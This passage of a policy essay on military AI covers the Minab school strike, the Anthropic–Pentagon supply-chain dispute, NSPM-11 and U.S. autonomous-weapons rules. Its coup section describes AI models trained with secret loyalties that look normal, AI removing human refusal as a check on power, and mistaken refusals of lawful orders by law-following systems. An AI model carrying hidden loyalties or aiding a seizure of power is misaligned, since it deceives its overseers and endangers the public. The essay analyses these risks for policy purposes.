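Baker writes that nobody searched for the Minab school online, and that at a thousand decisions an hour nobody was going to. The actual pace was probably slower. At a thousand decisions an hour, 20 people would have 72 seconds for each target. If they had five days to finalise 1,000 targets and worked 12 hours a day, they would have 72 minutes for each. Centcom certainly had other work in those days, and the real numbers are not public. Still, looking up a set of coordinates on a commercial map takes perhaps five minutes. At that rate, the ten people on Centcom's civilian-harm team before the cuts could have checked all 1,000 sites in a little over eight hours, while the one who remained would have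 needed 83 hours.

The error also went uncorrected when there was no rush. In the more than six years between the analyst's note and the strike, the military had time to connect two databases or send a message from one office to another. The compressed schedule removed the last chances to find an error that already existed. Shanahan told reporters that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

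Commanders had a reason for speed that was independent of Maven: they wanted to disable Iran's forces before they could hit back. By the test this account has applied since the river crossing, the fast schedule served command. It is less clear that the number of targets did. Defense One quotes Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who saw "operational excellence" in the campaign but no causal mechanism connecting the targets to the aims of the war. Attacking a disused naval building would have contributed little to the plan even if the building had been empty, and nobody had to show otherwise before adding it to the list.

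### Goldfarb and Lindsay on the value of judgement

Lindsay himself draws a different conclusion from Baker's about how AI changes an army. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), he and the economist Avi Goldfarb divide a decision into data, a prediction drawn from the data, and judgement about what is worth doing and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Machine learning makes prediction easier, so people use more of it, and the data and judgement they need alongside it become more valuable. They conclude that armies with good AI will need better data and more human judgement.

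To see why this holds for targeting, suppose one in a hundred entries on a target list is really a civilian building. A force that can prepare 50 strikes per campaign from that list should expect to hit one such building every two campaigns. If software lets it prepare 1,000, it should expect to hit ten per campaign. Correcting the list would then prevent twenty times as much harm, which justifies assigning more analysts to it.

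Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to work well where data are plentiful and people agree on what they want, as in much of logistics and administration. They expect it to do badly where the situation is unfamiliar or the aims are disputed, which is common in command. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) takes a similarly conditional view. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), CSET researcher Emelia Probasco's study of the XVIII Airborne Corps, is the source of the comparison between 20 people and 2,000. Probasco credited the result largely to years of exercises in which soldiers and engineers revised the software together. In later work on military decision-making, CSET warned that such tools need a clear scope, sound data and operators who know when not to trust them.

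Minab fits this theory rather well. Maven could produce a ranked list in minutes, but the list depended on a database from the 1980s, and the Pentagon had dismissed nine tenths of its specialists in civilian harm. The Pentagon had cut back on data and judgement just as both became more valuable. Baker would accept most of that description, but he differs on whether an army is likely to do better. Goldfarb and Lindsay show that a force should invest in data and judgement once software makes prediction easy, while Baker explains why it may do the opposite. The official description of the work never included judgement, so a system that appears to do the same job with 20 people makes everybody else look unnecessary.

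The cuts to the civilian-harm teams don't quite prove Baker's point, because those teams were an official, funded programme. Hegseth cut them as part of a stated preference for "lethality", and no public evidence suggests that he did so because Maven had made them redundant. Politics explains the cuts better than the double bind does. Baker's theory better fits the staff who expected Maven to catch stale data, because they had let an unofficial check lapse in the belief that the software performed it.

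Defenders of AI can point out that software is also being used to prevent such errors. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Targeting experts have also proposed automatically checking targets against services such as Google Maps. Either measure could have saved the school. But Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven has reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate, and the new function may encourage the habit that allowed the error.

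The function may not help if staff check lists less carefully once they have it. Suppose a list contains ten civilian buildings and careful reviewers without the software would find six, leaving four. If the software finds eight and the reviewers still find 60% of the rest, about one remains. If the reviewers stop looking, two remain. If they stop looking and the software finds only half, because the other buildings are missing from its maps as well, five remain, which is worse than careful review without the software. Centcom could find out which of these is happening by putting known errors into test lists and counting how many its staff catch with the function on and off.

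## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026: who may limit a system's use

On 27 February 2026, the day before the first American strikes on Iran, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, one of the language models inside Maven. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had refused to let the Pentagon use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute was about whether a supplier may limit what an armed force does with its product. It also bears on the larger problem that soldiers can refuse an unlawful order but the machines that replace them might not.

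### From a usage policy to a blacklist

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon were good at first. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, in March 2025. That July it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

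In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause in all of the department's AI contracts.

Two incidents added to the Pentagon's distrust. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With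 Anthropic* (2026). The court record does not show what the executive was worried about or that Anthropic tried to stop anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created mainly to guard against foreign saboteurs. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), pointing out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

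After Trump's order on the 27th, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations of 3 March were narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the letter he received covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The morning after the designations, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

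### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California on 27 August. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon.

| Question | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct does the law cover? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
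| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
| Outcome | Lin struck down the designation | The designation stands |

The Washington case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The law covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives, which he was willing to call noble, don't matter. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that this reading could cover a software company merely because it can cut off a customer who hasn't paid. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" should take its meaning from the hostile acts listed beside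 it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her as saying that otherwise a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The different wording of the two laws can explain why one designation fell and the other survived, but not why the courts disagreed about free speech, because both were considering the same events. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints a passage in which Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without losing work, and that the Pentagon acted only when the contract talks failed. Lin gave more weight to the government's own words. Michael's four-page risk assessment listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation.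 The contract dispute explains the timing better, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

The judges also emphasised different facts about how much control Anthropic has. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. An installed model stays the same until a new one replaces it, and the Pentagon tests each new model first. Katsas wrote that Anthropic could train its restrictions into the model before delivery, so officials could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage" when they needed it. The court pointed out that Claude had already refused some government users' requests. One case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but that agency was using the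 ordinary commercial model.

Testing reduces this risk without removing it. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 100,000, a test with 10,000 requests has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. Government lawyers made a general version of this argument at a hearing in July, when they called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them (Fortune, 2026). But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. The argument also supports Anthropic's position on weapons, because if the Pentagon can't predict when a model will fail to fire, it also can't predict when the model will fire at the wrong people.

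Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling stretches a law about hostile foreigners to cover nearly every contractor. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among the request's supporters (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive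 since 2018. The court had announced no decision by early December, so the Pentagon's ban remained in force.

### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

While the lawsuits were under way, Trump turned part of the Pentagon's position into general policy. On 5 June he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI throughout the military and intelligence agencies. It also orders a revision of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Two of its clauses concern suppliers.

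Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or prevent its use. A company must also be unable to modify the system materially without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause covers what a supplier could do, so a company with a remote off switch would fail the test even if it had promised never to use the switch.

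Section 3(b) requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This also applies to subcontractors. Agencies may end a contract for default, if the supplier broke it, or for convenience, which requires no fault. They may grant exceptions of up to a year for pressing needs, but must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

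According to a legal summary on Mondaq, section 3(b) is an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, but the text is less clear. If Lin is right about the facts, Anthropic already meets much of section 2(c), since it can't interfere with a model after delivery. A purely contractual ban on certain uses doesn't disable anything, but the company might go to court to enforce it, and an agency could call that a capability to "prevent use". Refusals that the company trains into the model before delivery are also hard to classify, because the government might knowingly accept them or might treat them as a way of preventing use.

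The memorandum also forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". This sounds similar to one of Anthropic's conditions, but Amodei was mainly worried about legal surveillance. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. A final provision prevents anyone from enforcing the memorandum against the government in court.

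### The case for the government and the case for the maker

The best argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president, and Congress can restrict surveillance or ban a weapon, but neither can remove Amodei. This applies even for people who trust Anthropic. If they welcome its restrictions because they seem sensible, they would also have to accept those of a supplier with worse judgement, or with business interests in a hostile country. Such restrictions also create a practical problem. Suppose a destroyer's defences use software from five companies, each with its own list of prohibited uses. When forty drones approach, the crew would need to know which program may do what, and calling a company for an exception would be absurd. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), a statement for a think tank aligned with Trump, the lawyer Joel Thayer similarly criticises Lin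 for giving too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

The best argument for Anthropic is that it knows how Claude fails. Amodei thinks autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but he objects to using current models because they aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets by themselves. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them, but it had not accepted. A ladder maker who knows that a ladder breaks under 150 kilograms may refuse to sell it for that load. One might reply, as Robert Sparrow did about programmers, that a buyer who has been warned accepts the risk. But the civilians near a target haven't accepted it, and a maker that expects its product to kill some of them by mistake has its own reason to refuse.

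That argument covers only one of the two restrictions, and only until the models improve. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended, but Amodei's main reason for the surveillance restriction is political. Agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Congress should decide whether to allow this, but a company needn't help in the meantime, just as Google wasn't obliged to stay with Project Maven in 2018.

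The two arguments conflict less than the lawsuits suggest. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon may choose other suppliers, and Lin ruled that it may. In Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argues that the government could have just stopped buying Claude, while the government's lawyer replies that it had to act quickly. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could drop Claude altogether instead of reviewing its uses system by system. Yet the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove the model. This doesn't prove bad faith, since replacing a distrusted part can take time, but it makes it harder to see why the government needed to do more than stop buying Claude.

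It seems reasonable for a supplier to refuse a task before it signs a contract, for reasons the buyer can read and test. A supplier who can intervene during an operation shares command without answering for the result. By that standard, Anthropic's written restrictions were acceptable, but the real-time calls Michael described were not, if the company really proposed them.

### Orders that people can refuse

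Amodei also wrote that autonomous weapons can't be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day. Part of that judgement is knowing when to disobey. Under the Rome Statute, soldiers who commit a war crime cannot use a manifestly unlawful order as a defence. Refusal has sometimes changed the course of events. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of the Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. But when the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the army replaced him and went ahead.

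In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove this check. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, so power is always somewhat spread out. If machines can do their work, a leader no longer needs their consent. The paper described three ways a few people might then take power.

- *Open loyalty to a leader.* A head of state could have military and government AI systems built to put his or her orders above the law. Competition with rivals could push armed forces to adopt such systems before anyone has agreed on safeguards.
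- *Secret loyalty.* Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve them while it appeared to behave normally. If the military then used that model, or used it to build others, the hidden loyalty could spread.
- *Exclusive access.* A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or outmanoeuvre everyone else.

A coup is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. If it needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of warning somebody outside, the plot has about a 0.004 per cent chance of staying secret. If machines reduce the number to 20, the chance rises to about 82 per cent. Real soldiers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but a smaller group is still easier to select and control. The XVIII Airborne Corps's comparison of 20 soldiers using Maven with 2,000 staff in 2003 was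 about ordinary targeting, but it shows how far the number of people needed for one part of an army's work might fall.

A government that already had such forces would have little reason to accept limits on them, which weakens the case for waiting. There are still good reasons to think the danger isn't immediate. Sceptics can point out that no army is close to this, since Ukraine's drones still need crews to launch and repair them, and a coup needs people to hold buildings and run ministries afterwards. They can also argue that soldiers obey unlawful orders often enough that their ability to refuse is already a weak check.

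The argument also supports both sides of the Anthropic dispute. Davidson and his co-authors worried about the heads of AI companies as well as heads of state. NSPM-11's ban on supplier control would make it harder for a company's leaders to use an army's software for their own purposes, but it would also remove one outsider able to refuse the president.

### Machines that refuse illegal orders

One response is to design AI systems to refuse illegal orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended that developers and governments require AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and that outside experts check models for hidden loyalties. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the lawyers Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argued that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law,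 and should refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They called an agent without this limit an "AI henchman".

Earlier writers had imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors pointed out that language models can already read and reason about laws as legislators wrote them. They also proposed that the law place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. An agent that only refuses does not arrest anyone or take command. If a president ordered it to plan the detention of opposition legislators, it would decline, and the president would have to find people to plan it.

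A coup is an easy case for a law-following system, but combat is harder because legality often depends on facts the system can't check. A system that relied on the American target list would have approved the strike on the Minab school, and a commander could deceive it by entering false data. Proportionality is even harder to judge because the military advantage of an attack may depend on plans the system doesn't have.

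Mistaken refusals would be a problem even with an accurate system. Suppose a force issues 1,000 orders a day, one of which is unlawful, and the system judges 99 per cent of orders correctly. It will probably catch the unlawful order, but it will also refuse about ten lawful ones. Officers who find that ten refusals in eleven are wrong will soon override them by habit. An enemy could also learn what triggers a refusal and provoke refusals deliberately, for example by painting hospital symbols on ammunition lorries.

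Designers could reduce these errors by having the system refuse only manifestly unlawful orders, roughly the standard for soldiers, and refer doubtful ones to a military lawyer. Referral would work where there is time, but not for a missile defence system with seconds to fire. Somebody must also be able to correct a wrong refusal. If the president alone can do so, the protection against a coup disappears. Requiring agreement from people in separate chains of command would preserve more of that protection but cause delay. Retraining would need the same safeguard, because anyone who can change the model unnoticed can remove its refusals.

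It also matters whose interpretation of the law the system follows. If it accepts whatever the president's lawyers write, it may refuse very little that the president wants. If it relies on its own reading of statutes and court rulings, its developers will have considerable influence over the armed forces, which is what the Pentagon feared from Anthropic. Courts could settle some questions beforehand, but they rarely do so for military operations. Law-following AI therefore seems more promising as a safeguard against a flagrant seizure of power than as a judge of individual air strikes.

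Such a system appears compatible with "all lawful uses", since it would refuse only unlawful ones. It would not prevent the legal surveillance that worried Amodei. NSPM-11 even requires military AI to comply with applicable laws. But under Katsas's reading of "manipulate", a company that trained a model to refuse illegal orders would also be manipulating it, whatever its motives, and a defense secretary who considered those refusals a security risk could try to exclude the company. The Pentagon could remove that danger by writing the refusals into its contracts and testing for them itself.

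## American rules on human judgement in targeting

Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, does not prohibit them. It also does not require a person to approve each attack, although officials have repeatedly said that it does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023.

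### What the directive covers

The Department of Defense directive classifies weapons by whether an operator selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. A Ukrainian drone that locks onto a target its operator has selected would therefore be semi-autonomous, while one that searches for any tank of a certain model would be autonomous.

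Designers of both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive never defines "appropriate", but it lists conditions that support judgement. The services must test the weapon realistically against an enemy who adapts, and certify that its operators are trained. The controls must show operators what the weapon is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request more instructions.

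Many autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

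| System | How the directive treats it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile aimed at a building that an officer chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone on target lock | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while an operator supervises | Autonomous, but defensive | No |
| Aircraft that searches an area for enemy bombers | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Mine or cyber weapon | Outside the directive | No |

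The defensive exemption covers supervised weapons that protect bases, ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks by firing at objects rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit it, so a weapon like the one that killed three allied airmen in 2003 would not need the senior review. Another exemption covers autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. An autonomous weapon that selects people to attack needs the review unless the deputy secretary waives it for "urgent military need", and the waiver clause sets no time limit.

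Outsiders can't easily tell how the reviews work in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon.

Maven appears to fall outside the directive because it recommends targets but does not fire on them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this boundary is out of date and that the Pentagon should treat software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If it did, rules about testing and monitoring would apply to the kind of software that handled the Minab target.

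### An attack that nobody approves

Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, gives the example of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, a drone that flies alongside piloted fighters (*Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). In the version now under development, a pilot oversees any use of force. A later version might hunt enemy bombers by itself.

Suppose a commander sends four of these drones over a stretch of sea for three hours, with orders to attack bombers. The software has passed its tests and both senior reviews. The enemy jams every radio link, and one of the drones fires on an aircraft that matches its stored pattern of a bomber. No person saw the target or could have called off the attack. In Horowitz's view, the system can still satisfy the directive, because a person judged in advance that force was justified against this kind of target in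 this place, and that person answers for the result.

The directive also expects people to be able to deactivate AI that misbehaves, which they can't do through a jammed link. But Horowitz also considers it acceptable to use a missile that nobody can overrule after launch, since some guided missiles already in service can't be overruled either.

Deciding how many mistakes to accept is harder. Suppose 200 other aircraft cross the area in those three hours, and the software mistakes one in a thousand for a bomber. The chance that the drones attack at least one of them is about 18 per cent. The directive requires the services to reduce such risks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" but gives no figure. Senior reviewers could accept 18 per cent far from any air route in a desperate war and reject it near an airport, and both decisions would be consistent with the directive.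 Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to justify in a "cleaner" setting. He considers an autonomous tank one of the hardest weapons to build and test because it would encounter such a variety of things.

### "Always in the loop"

The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", and Horowitz writes that his office left it out on purpose. The phrase suggests continuous supervision, which even many ordinary weapons lack. He also thinks it confuses the decision to authorise a mission, which a person always makes, with the decision to fire at a particular target.

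This confusion has lasted for years. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. That statement makes the policy sound stricter than it is.

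By then the Pentagon had already planned for less human involvement. In April 2026 it approved, without announcing it, a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the manual that sets out the six-phase cycle. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and future ones as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move people from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". The chapter adds that the speed of future wars and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

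The same doctrine warns staff against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on the history of automation in targeting says that automation does not replace human thinking. The doctrine also has new material on reducing civilian harm, though Bloomberg could not establish whether any of it reflected the Minab strike. It says AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them.

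When Bloomberg asked about the new chapter, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The reply doesn't strictly contradict the chapter, since the official was describing the present and the chapter describes the future. But whether the reply is true depends on what counts as "critical" and as "AI". The Navy's Phalanx gun has for decades selected and fired at incoming missiles in automatic mode. The reply is true of Phalanx only if the gun's software doesn't count as AI, or if switching on automatic mode is the only critical decision.

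### The update due in September

President Trump's NSPM-11 memorandum gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new version of the directive. By early December there was no sign of a published update to the 2023 text. The Pentagon may have finished a new version and kept it internal, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters.

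The White House wants the new directive to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and wants the Pentagon to review it every year. Its short instruction does not mention human judgement. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) said the update might relax the rules for non-lethal or less risky systems while "retaining human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems". The 2023 directive contains no such requirement, so the update would have to create one.

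In a letter from his office (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the new version would prevent autonomous systems from attacking American troops, and requested answers by 26 June. Horowitz was less worried. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, where he and Nguyen assess the memorandum separately, he finds more continuity than change. He thought an update made sense because the technology was changing so fast, but he doubted whether people would trust this White House to keep its promises of accountability.

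### A standard without a minimum

The case for a flexible standard is that weapons and settings differ too much for one rule. A crew under attack by a salvo of missiles has no time to approve each shot, and the Navy has recently used the Phalanx gun against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. A single rule would either make that gun useless or allow an autonomous tank in a town to do almost anything. The American government has opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" for a similar reason. Horowitz thinks the phrase implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. In his view, people keep responsibility because a commander always authorises the use of force.

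Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, which examined the text with Human Rights Watch, warned that the directive could make such weapons easier to develop instead of controlling them. Their criticism is strongest on the word "appropriate", because the directive sets minimum procedures, such as testing and legal review, but names no decision about a target that a person must always make. It is therefore unclear what would count as too little judgement once three officials had approved a weapon.

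This also weakens the argument from accountability. If a drone shoots down an airliner over the sea, investigators can identify the commander who sent it. But to show that the commander was at fault, they need a standard the commander failed to meet, and "appropriate" is too vague to help much. The Patriot and Minab cases are not reassuring either, since nobody is publicly known to have been disciplined for them.

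The variety of weapons doesn't prevent the Pentagon from writing firm rules for some of them. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress has considered setting minimums for other weapons too. A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, lists several of them:

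- operators must be able to supervise the system and intervene or terminate its actions;
- it must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- it must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- the Pentagon must track failures and near misses in a central repository.

Some of these requirements would restrict the military more than others. A strict duty to let operators terminate an attack could rule out the bomber-hunting drones whenever the enemy jams the link, and perhaps missiles that nobody can recall. That may be too great a restriction in a war against a well-equipped enemy. Keeping records would rarely stop a weapon from working, and it would help with the problem that arose in Libya, where nobody could establish whether a person or a drone had chosen the targets. An aircraft that fires missiles and returns to base could easily preserve its record,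 but a weapon destroyed in the attack would have to transmit it first.

The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had not finished the bill by mid-November, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain after the Democrats won the midterm elections. The Senate bill would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two thirds.

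### What Trump and Xi said about human control

An even looser commitment came out of Trump's meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* shows that he described the agreement in several ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human involved.

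VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The Chinese state news agency Xinhua did publish a version of what Xi had told Trump. In that version, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". The quoted passage does not mention military decisions or say that Trump agreed.

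Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had put a narrower agreement on record. The White House announced in writing that both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the Chinese summary repeated this, so each government could at least quote that text to the other.

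Bessent's versions differ greatly in what they would forbid. If humans must take part in every military decision that AI makes, the drones over the sea might be forbidden, because the software chose which aircraft to attack. If only the launch of a major operation requires a human, almost nothing is forbidden. The war in Gaza and the campaign against Iran would both meet that requirement, because people launched them. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

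### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While the update to the directive was overdue, Hegseth was creating an organisation to bring autonomous weapons into service faster. On 30 September 2026 he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports his view that Ukraine's lesson was the need for a system built to adapt quickly. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command, and set out its dates in a memo of 30 November. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives these:

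| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces, and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress about the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Send Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

The president can create the command himself if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the Senate must confirm its commander. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* adds that the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. The Senate committee's bill would create a similar command with more limited purchasing powers.

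The memo describes the command's mission as building cheap unmanned forces quickly and in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons used against them. This is a sensible concern for a force that fires expensive missiles at cheap drones, but staff can improve the ratio without getting closer to any military aim, as Seventh Air Force did with its truck count. A $2,000 drone that destroys a $100,000 lorry wins the exchange fifty to one, even if the lorry was empty and the enemy has plenty more. An organisation founded to promote one kind of weapon also has an obvious reason to find uses for it, which is how Langdon Winner thought reverse adaptation begins. The command doesn't exist yet, so this is only a risk to watch for.

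### Chain of command, civilians or speed

The directive mainly protects commanders from weapons that do things they did not intend. It defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or things that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow. Civilians benefit when the commander means to spare them and has the right information. But the missiles at Minab went to the building that planners had selected. Better control over the weapon would not have helped, because the mistake was in the target list.

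NSPM-11 emphasises the chain of command even more. It makes commanders "responsible and accountable", but the duties it attaches to that responsibility concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans. It mentions harm to civilians in war only in the introduction, as something AI can help to minimise. The memorandum does require AI systems to operate within applicable law, which includes the law of armed conflict.

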